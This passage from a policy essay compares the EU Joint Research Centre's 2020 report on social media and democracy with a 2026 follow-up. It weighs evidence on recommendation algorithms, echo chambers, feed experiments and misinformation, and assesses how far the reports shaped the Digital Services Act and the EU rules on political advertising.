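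Studies of real viewers have since weakened the claim about recommendations. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in 2021 that people watched far-right videos mostly because of their existing preferences, and found no evidence that recommendations systematically drove this viewing. A later study by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan, Robertson and colleagues found that people who did not subscribe to extremist channels rarely saw recommendations for them. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite that study's finding that 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to such channels.

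YouTube still hosts these channels, pays some of their creators and recommends similar content to subscribers. The evidence supports the 2020 report's criticism of the site's overall design, which includes these features, better than its criticism of the recommender system in particular. The popular idea that an algorithm leads ordinary viewers step by step into extremism has much less support.

### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

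Researchers who study political news have similar disagreements about who is responsible. A filter bubble is a narrow range of information selected by an algorithm, as when Facebook hides the other party's posts from you. An echo chamber is a like-minded environment that people form mainly by avoiding opposing views themselves, for example by unfollowing everyone who shares such posts.

The Joint Research Centre found the evidence on filter bubbles mixed. A study of 50,000 American online news readers found only small ideological differences between the news diets of two people picked at random. Polarisation had also grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Facebook's researchers concluded that users' choices, such as whom they befriended, narrowed what they saw more than the algorithm did, though Facebook had an obvious interest in that answer.

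The evidence on echo chambers was more worrying. A study of 3.8 million Twitter users found that they mostly discussed politics with people who shared their views, but mixed more freely when talking about sport or entertainment. Another study found that only about 20% of the American public read untrustworthy conservative websites heavily. Such groups can still matter a good deal because their members are among the people most likely to vote.

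In the 2026 report, Scharfbillig and colleagues use data from about 208 million Facebook users to attribute roughly a third of ideological segregation to the algorithm and the rest to people's preference for engaging with content they agree with. The split can only be approximate, because the algorithm learns from users' earlier clicks, so some of the segregation attributed to it stems from their own choices.

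They also describe echo chambers as marked more by hostility between groups than by isolation. People often see opposing views, but in posts that mock those views. This fits the cycle-lane example, in which angry opponents helped to spread the insult. Showing people more of the other side may therefore not help, and in some experiments it has increased polarisation.

### Experiments on live feeds

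The best way to separate an algorithm's effects from those of users' own choices is to change some people's feeds at random. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did this with outside researchers around the 2020 US election, and they published the first results in 2023. More recent experiments have looked at X.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Newest posts first | No detectable fall in polarisation |
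| Facebook, 2020 | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | No measurable change in attitudes |
| X, published 2025 | Posts with antidemocratic or hostile partisan content moved down | Less hostility towards the other party |
| X, published 2026 | Ranked feed turned on | More conservative opinions, no change in partisan hostility |
| X, published 2026 | Ranked feed turned off | No comparable change |

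The second result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a filter bubble. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that reducing exposure to like-minded sources did not bring the predicted fall in polarised or extreme attitudes. If narrow feeds were a major cause of polarisation, widening them should reduce it, though a few months may be too short to undo years of habit.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) gives two more reasons for caution. An algorithm may already have influenced whom people follow, and a short experiment leaves those connections in place. A chronological feed also contains posts that friends found through their own ranked feeds and shared. We can therefore learn from these experiments what happens when one person's feed changes, but much less about what would happen if everyone's feed changed.

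Scharfbillig and colleagues discuss the chronological-feed experiment only in a footnote. They point out that Facebook changed its ordinary feed during the study to reduce misinformation before the election, which could have made the two groups more alike. The objection is fair, but such an important null result belonged in the main text.

The 2025 experiment on X has clearer results. Researchers reordered posts in participants' feeds without the company's help. Moving hostile content down reduced dislike of the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, which is about as much as it had grown in three years in the United States. The experiment shows that a less hostile ranking can help, which is more useful to a regulator than an estimate of who is to blame.

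In the 2026 experiment, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active X users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) explains that the ranked feed favoured conservative content and political activists over traditional news outlets. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, and users kept following such accounts after it was turned off. This helps explain why turning the ranked feed on changed opinions but turning it off did not.

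Scharfbillig and colleagues rightly argue from this asymmetry that the Facebook result does not show the algorithm to be harmless. But they then describe the possibility that the algorithm polarised people in the first place as "now repeatedly confirmed", and the 2026 experiment does not confirm it. The feed in that experiment moved people to the right, which matters in a democracy, but neither switch affected hostility between parties.

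Evidence from Europe is thinner. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that X's default feed showed more content from the AfD than from any other party. This may be partly because posts from parties at the extremes attract more likes and reposts, but unknown factors linked to party also played a part. Nobody has shown that the extra visibility won the AfD votes.

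Other researchers are now testing replacements for engagement ranking. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement* (2026) tried five in a large field experiment. Four were designed to reduce polarisation, for example by showing posts that challenge political stereotypes, and the fifth added news.

### Who sees misinformation, and why it spreads

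Exposure to false content is very uneven. On Facebook, the 20% of users with the most conservative news diets accounted for 62% of exposure to fake news sources, according to Scharfbillig and colleagues. In the United States, older people also read and share more false content. This may not hold in Europe, where one study in Germany, Greece and Poland found no difference between younger and older adults before they were taught to rely less on misinformation.

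False stories spread partly because they are new and surprising. The Joint Research Centre cites research on Twitter in which false stories were more novel than true ones and provoked more surprise and disgust. Ranking posts by engagement favours content that provokes such reactions, but people share the stories. In March 2020, a little-known Twitter user promoted chloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. A better-connected user picked it up, then Elon Musk, then a Fox News presenter, and President Trump praised the drug at a press conference, all within about eight days.

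Some people may repeat a falsehood out of loyalty. In one experiment, researchers showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Obama's 2009 inauguration and Trump's in 2017, and asked which had more people. Trump's crowd was obviously smaller, yet 15% of Trump voters chose it, rising to 26% among the highly educated. Education is unlikely to have made the difference harder to see, so these voters probably knew the right answer, and a fact-check can do little for people who already know it.

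The 2026 report estimates that misinformation makes up about 1–10% of the civic and news content people consume online, rising to 10–30% on contentious topics such as climate, health and the war in Ukraine. These ranges combine different measurements. Untrustworthy sites received under 1% of visits to news websites in Germany and the UK between 2017 and 2021, and 4% in France and the United States. Yet they attracted 23% of engagement with news on Facebook in France and 19% in the United States. Engagement counts reactions, so a few very active users can push untrustworthy sites' share of it far above their share of what most people see.

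Estimates for particular topics often cover the content available, which may differ from what people watch. One study found misinformation in all of the top 50 TikTok videos on prostate cancer screening, but few people ever search for them. The share of people who hold false beliefs is a third measure. According to the report, 47% of older adults are misinformed about important health issues, but many of them could have formed those beliefs long before they joined Facebook.

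Counting falsehoods can also miss the more harmful content. Posts about COVID-19 vaccines that fact-checkers had flagged as false made up only 0.3% of vaccine-related views on Facebook. Accurate but misleading posts reached over 20% of US users, and researchers estimated that they increased vaccine hesitancy 46 times as much as the flagged posts did. A true report of a death after vaccination can mislead if it leaves out how rare such deaths are, and a platform that removes only false claims will leave it up.

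### What changed in the 2026 diagnosis

Scharfbillig and colleagues go further than the 2020 report, which already covered more than false news stories, by treating misinformation as a symptom as well as a cause. Inequality and distrust make people receptive to misinformation, which can then deepen their distrust. They call the result a "fantasy-industrial complex", in which politicians, platform owners, influencers and ordinary users build rival versions of reality without any central plan. They also see whole platforms, such as X and Bluesky, dividing along political lines, and call these "echo platforms".

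Platform owners get more of the blame than in 2020. After X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump in July 2024, Republican-leaning accounts became more visible on the platform relative to Democratic ones. An owner who wants to favour one side is a different problem from software that promotes anger by accident, because changing what the software optimises will not stop the owner.

The report also accepts a lower standard of proof, called "minimum viable evidence". It recommends that governments start testing remedies before science has firmly established the harm, and it counts preprints from reputable teams as evidence. This is sensible for a cheap measure that a government can easily reverse. But the lower standard does not make the findings any more certain, and the report sometimes presents them as if it did.

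The 2020 report mentioned deepfakes but otherwise said little about generative AI. The 2026 report finds only limited evidence that generative AI has transformed recent elections. It is more concerned that fluent answers give people an illusion of knowledge, which it calls "epistemia". It overstates the case in claiming that language models do not say "I don't know", since current chatbots sometimes do, and many can search for sources. Its example of AI video is stronger. The monitoring company NewsGuard got OpenAI's Sora 2 to produce videos making false claims in 16 of 20 attempts. Convincing fakes are therefore easy to make, though their makers still have to get people to watch and believe them.

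## How far the reports shaped European law

The 2020 report came out just in time to influence two major EU initiatives. The Joint Research Centre finished the manuscript in August 2020, with a preface expressing the hope that policymakers would find it useful for both, and published it on 27 October, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Soziale Medien, eine Gefahr für die Demokratie?* (2020). The European Commission's *On the European democracy action plan* (2020), a programme on elections, media freedom and disinformation, followed on 3 December. On 15 December the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulation on online intermediaries that places the heaviest duties on the largest platforms and search engines.

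The report cannot have prompted either initiative, because the Commission had already announced both (launch notice in PubAffairs Bruxelles, *New Joint Research Centre report shows influence of social media*). It could still have affected their content, and officials could learn what was in it before publication. Four Commission departments sent people to the March 2020 workshop on the scenarios for 2035, including DG CNECT, which drafted the DSA, and DG JUST, which worked on political advertising. Their attendance gave them the opportunity to use the JRC's ideas but does not show that they did.

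### One footnote

The Action Plan cites the JRC's 2020 report in its introduction, in a footnote to the European Commission's statement that online campaign tools have become more powerful by combining personal data and artificial intelligence with psychological profiling and microtargeting.

The footnote shows that at least one of the drafters knew the report and thought it supported the point. But officials sometimes write a sentence first and look for a reference afterwards, so the drafters may not have learned the point from the report, and the plan might have been the same without it.

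Other footnotes cite a public consultation, another influence besides the reports. Among respondents, 96% supported stronger disclosure rules, including on where political content comes from; 91% wanted open archives of political adverts; and 82% wanted every advert to disclose its targeting criteria. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures do not measure public opinion, but they gave the Commission a reason to propose disclosure rules regardless of what its scientists thought.

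The JRC's report had little time to influence the DSA, since it came out only seven weeks before the date on the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2020), which accompanied the proposal. Even if the full assessment cites the JRC, that citation would have the same limits as the one in the Action Plan. Showing that the report changed the law would take evidence such as a series of drafts in which a clause appears after officials read the report, or a drafter's account of where the clause came from. The Commission's own project page, Knowledge4Policy's *Technology and Democracy*, recommends the report to policymakers but does not credit it with changing any law. The JRC's staff would probably have mentioned such a success there if they had known of one.

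### The proposals and the law

Many of the 2020 proposals do resemble rules that the EU later adopted.

| Proposal in 2020 | Law now | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what ranking algorithms optimise for and which variables they use | Platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more (DSA, Article 27) | No explicit duty to state what the system optimises for |
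| Let users refuse ranking algorithms or change their variables | The largest platforms must offer an option that does not rely on profiling (Article 38) | Users get an alternative feed, not control over the variables |
| Allow independent audits of algorithms for bias | The largest platforms must undergo a yearly independent audit (Article 37) | The platform pays the auditor, who checks compliance with the DSA |
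| Give independent researchers access to data | Vetted researchers can request data from the largest platforms (Article 40) | The research must concern risks to society in the EU, or ways to reduce them |
| Put all political adverts in a central public archive | The largest platforms must archive all adverts (Article 39), and Regulation 2024/900 provides for a European repository of online political ones | The Commission, not an independent authority, is responsible for the repository |
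| Create regulators who can demand data and algorithms | National regulators and the Commission share enforcement, and the Commission can demand both from the largest platforms | The Commission supervises the largest platforms itself |
| Ban microtargeting in political adverts | Online targeting with personal data requires explicit consent (Regulation 2024/900, Article 18) | Some targeting remains legal |

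The resemblance is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the JRC did not invent most of these ideas. It acknowledges that its list of transparency measures was inspired by the think tank New America's adaptation of the Ranking Digital Rights index, which scores technology companies on what they disclose. The first three rows of the table come from that list. Campaigners could have taken the same ideas directly to the Commission or to members of the European Parliament.

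Drafters could also copy existing practice. By 2020, Facebook kept political adverts in a public library for seven years, and a 2018 French law required large platforms to report on paid political content before elections.

The DSA's ban on dark patterns is weak evidence of the JRC's influence. The 2020 report describes dark patterns as a problem, but its policy chapter does not call for a ban, and the Commission's proposal for the DSA did not include one. Parliament pushed for the ban, which became Article 25. It also pushed for rules against using profiling to target adverts at minors, or using sensitive data such as religion or political opinions to profile anyone for adverts. If the JRC influenced these rules, it did so through Parliament rather than the Commission's draft.

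Article 25 also excludes practices already covered by the GDPR or by the EU's law on unfair commercial practices. It therefore largely leaves out consent pop-ups, which provide some of the best evidence on manipulative design.

### Political adverts: restrictions instead of a ban

The strongest evidence of the JRC's influence concerns political microtargeting. The JRC suggested a ban, the Action Plan cited its report on the subject, and the Commission promised to look at "further restricting" the practice. But the Action Plan cited the report to support its description of the problem, not the remedy. The Commission's main remedy was transparency, which the consultation had also favoured.

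Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, sets three conditions for using personal data to target political adverts online. The organisation responsible for the data must have collected it from the person concerned, that person must have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, and the targeting must not involve profiling based on sensitive data. The regulation also protects people more than a year below voting age.

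A party can therefore still show one advert to young renters and another to older homeowners, provided both groups gave their age and housing details themselves and agreed to this use. These conditions deal with secret inferences, but not with the JRC's main argument for a ban, which was that politicians answer to broad constituencies, so everyone should see their messages. Even when renters consent, homeowners don't see what the party promised them. A public archive helps a little, mainly because journalists may check it.

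### Proposals the EU did not adopt

The JRC also suggested that platforms might have to pause behavioural experiments during elections. Facebook had once altered the emotional content of people's feeds without their explicit consent, and no outside ethics committee controls such tests. Even a tiny effect could matter across millions of voters, and a company could pass off a deliberate intervention as a routine design change.

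Neither the DSA nor Regulation 2024/900 requires a pause, though the DSA does make the largest platforms assess risks to elections, including before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A complete pause would stop platforms from testing remedies for disinformation when they are most needed. A similar rule in the United States would have blocked Meta's experiments with outside researchers around the 2020 election. Outside ethical review would deal with much of the danger while allowing such experiments to continue.

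Several other suggestions have no real counterpart in either law:

- Allow only political adverts that candidates have bought and approved.
- Fact-check every political advert.
- Send users a yearly summary of when companies sold their data.
- Publish an inventory of the sensitive traits a company can infer about each user.

The first of these would have silenced unions and charities as well as foreign agents. Regulation 2024/900 is more precise, barring most sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote.

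### Does the DSA understand its users?

The JRC's central argument in 2020 was that lawmakers should base rules on how people actually behave. If they had done so in the DSA, we would expect good behavioural evidence behind the law's procedures. Ortolani, Vahed and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Digital Services Act and the psychology of social media content reporting* that such evidence is scarce.

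Ortolani and colleagues' main example is Article 16, which requires platforms to let people report illegal content. For this to work, a user who sees a threatening post has to suspect that it is illegal, feel that reporting it is worthwhile and trust the platform to respond. The user must also declare a good-faith belief that the report is accurate. The researchers point out that lawmakers had little experimental evidence on any of this. As a result, platforms and courts have little to guide them when they interpret people's beliefs and intentions, and the effects of the rules are hard to predict.

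The distinction between legal and illegal content may also matter less in practice than in law. Early research on the DSA's public database found that platforms based up to 99.8% of moderation on their own terms of service rather than on illegality.

The researchers ran an experiment in which 300 social media users in the EU judged 66 images presented as posts. Half of the participants were told that they were responsible for identifying harmful content. The experiment can show whether responsibility changes what people report, but not how well they recognise illegal content, because probably none of the images was illegal in itself. The researchers accept that their results alone would not justify reforming the law, but they want the results to inform its review in 2027.

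One answer to the criticism is that the DSA does not depend only on ordinary users. Reports of illegal content from specialist organisations, known as trusted flaggers, get priority, and the largest platforms must look for risks themselves. The DSA also lets users appeal against moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems. According to Scharfbillig and colleagues, users have appealed against 165 million decisions, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. However, people who appeal usually want their own post or account back, while reporting a stranger's post mostly benefits others, so the appeals are weak evidence of whether enough people will report content.

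### Enforcement so far

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose to society every year and take steps to reduce them. The duty is broad enough to cover products that do not yet exist, as the JRC wanted, but it leaves companies and regulators to argue about what counts as enough. The assessments by Bing, X, Snapchat and TikTok all mention echo chambers, illegal content and hate speech. Scharfbillig and colleagues take this as evidence that the platforms know what their algorithms can do. It may be, but a company can list a risk to comply with the law without having measured it. The DSA also creates no liability for harm to democracy as such, even where someone could prove that a platform caused it.

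The Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. It objected that X sold blue ticks that could be mistaken for proof of identity, kept a poor advert archive and obstructed researchers. The JRC had raised all three subjects (deceptive design, archives and data access) in 2020. The fine did not concern how X ranks posts, which is harder to investigate and probably matters more for politics.

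In February 2026 the Commission came closer to the JRC's concerns about the attention economy when it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and its highly personalised feed, broke the DSA. The finding is not final, and TikTok can respond to it.

Detailed rules on giving vetted researchers access to non-public platform data took effect only in October 2025. That month the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. Scharfbillig and colleagues doubt that platforms will follow the spirit of the new rules. They also report that dark patterns remain widespread, and that platforms have become only slightly better at detecting the sale of accounts for influence operations since the EU adopted the DSA.

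The rules on political adverts had a greater effect. Google and Meta stopped selling such adverts in the EU in autumn 2025, citing the demands and legal uncertainty of Regulation 2024/900. Twitter had banned them worldwide before the 2020 report came out, arguing that political reach "should be earned, not bought".

On those services, the result goes further than the ban the JRC proposed, since parties cannot buy even untargeted adverts. But campaigns can still post for free, and recommender systems determine who sees the posts. This favours parties good at provoking engagement and leaves less for the public archives to record. Paid influencers are another way round the rules. Evidence from Romania's elections in 2024 and 2025 suggests that foreign actors combined hired influencers with bot networks, while platforms neglected the laws on political advertising then in force.

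### Beyond the DSA

The 2026 report by Scharfbillig and colleagues came too late to shape the European Democracy Shield, the Commission's 2025 programme against foreign interference and disinformation. In April 2026 the JRC said that their work informs the Commission's efforts to protect democracy, including the rollout of the Shield. The report may affect how officials carry out the programme, but the documented influence so far is that of the Shield on the report. The researchers cite the Shield throughout and suggest tasks for bodies the Commission had already announced in it, such as a European network of fact-checkers.

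They want the EU to enforce its existing laws, but do not think this will be enough while platforms earn their money from attention. One option they discuss is a tax on digital advertising that rises with a company's size. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a rate of 50% on revenue above $500 million a year.

A 50% tax on advertising income would push a very large platform towards subscriptions only if they were already fairly profitable. If the platform could earn €10 per user from adverts or €6 from subscriptions, the tax would cut the advertising income to €5 and make subscriptions the better business. If subscriptions would bring in only €3, the platform would keep the adverts and have as much reason as before to hold people's attention. Subscription services also have a reason to keep their customers. Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that some people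 could not afford to pay for every app. The tax also faces a political obstacle, because EU tax laws generally need the agreement of every member state. A 2018 proposal for a much smaller digital tax failed because the member states did not all agree.

The researchers also suggest taxing platforms more if they carry more harmful content, which auditors would measure by sampling posts, much as an inspector tests a factory's waste water. They think this could avoid regulating speech. This is doubtful, because someone would have to decide which lawful posts are harmful, and platforms would have a financial reason to remove them. A tax on advertising revenue would avoid this problem.

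Another proposal would let people choose who ranks their feed. An "in situ data right", as the researchers call it, would let a Facebook user run an algorithm from a newspaper or a charity where Facebook already stores the user's data. This goes well beyond the DSA, which only requires the largest platforms to offer an alternative of their own. It would also limit an owner's power to favour one party. But many people never change default settings, and those who do may pick an algorithm that favours their side. If most ideological segregation comes from users' own preferences, as the same researchers estimate, more choice could increase that segregation.

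Scharfbillig and colleagues also want Europe to own more of its digital infrastructure. They support open networks such as Mastodon and the Eurosky project, and suggest that public bodies post there as well as on the big platforms. To show the danger of relying on foreign companies, they cite the case of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, whose email account Microsoft disabled in 2025 in connection with American sanctions.

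That is a good argument for governments to control their own email, but less clearly one for a European social network. Users gain little from a network their friends have not joined, and the researchers warn that European companies with the same business model could recreate the same problems. Experts they surveyed showed only moderate support for sovereignty. When asked for the most urgent actions, 18% named antitrust enforcement and digital sovereignty, while 25% named regulation of platforms and AI. The researchers reply that most of the other answers also depend on sovereignty, but the EU was able to fine X without owning the platform.

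Finally, they call for a "CERN for Data and Democracy", named after the European physics laboratory. The Joint Research Centre made the same comparison in 2020, when it proposed a publicly funded social network that citizens and scientists would design together. Its users would know about and consent to every experiment, and the network would distribute tools to help people judge what they read. The 2026 proposal focuses more on pooling Europe's scattered researchers to study platforms on an industrial scale, including by testing alternative algorithms.

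The change makes sense because people who join a public research network out of civic duty are unlikely to behave like teenagers on TikTok, so findings from one group might not apply to the other. But the newer plan would leave researchers dependent on platforms for data, which the older one was meant to avoid. A large laboratory studying TikTok couldn't produce its own data, as physicists at CERN do with collisions. It would have more staff and computers for analysis, but would still rely on access rules that platforms have been slow to follow.
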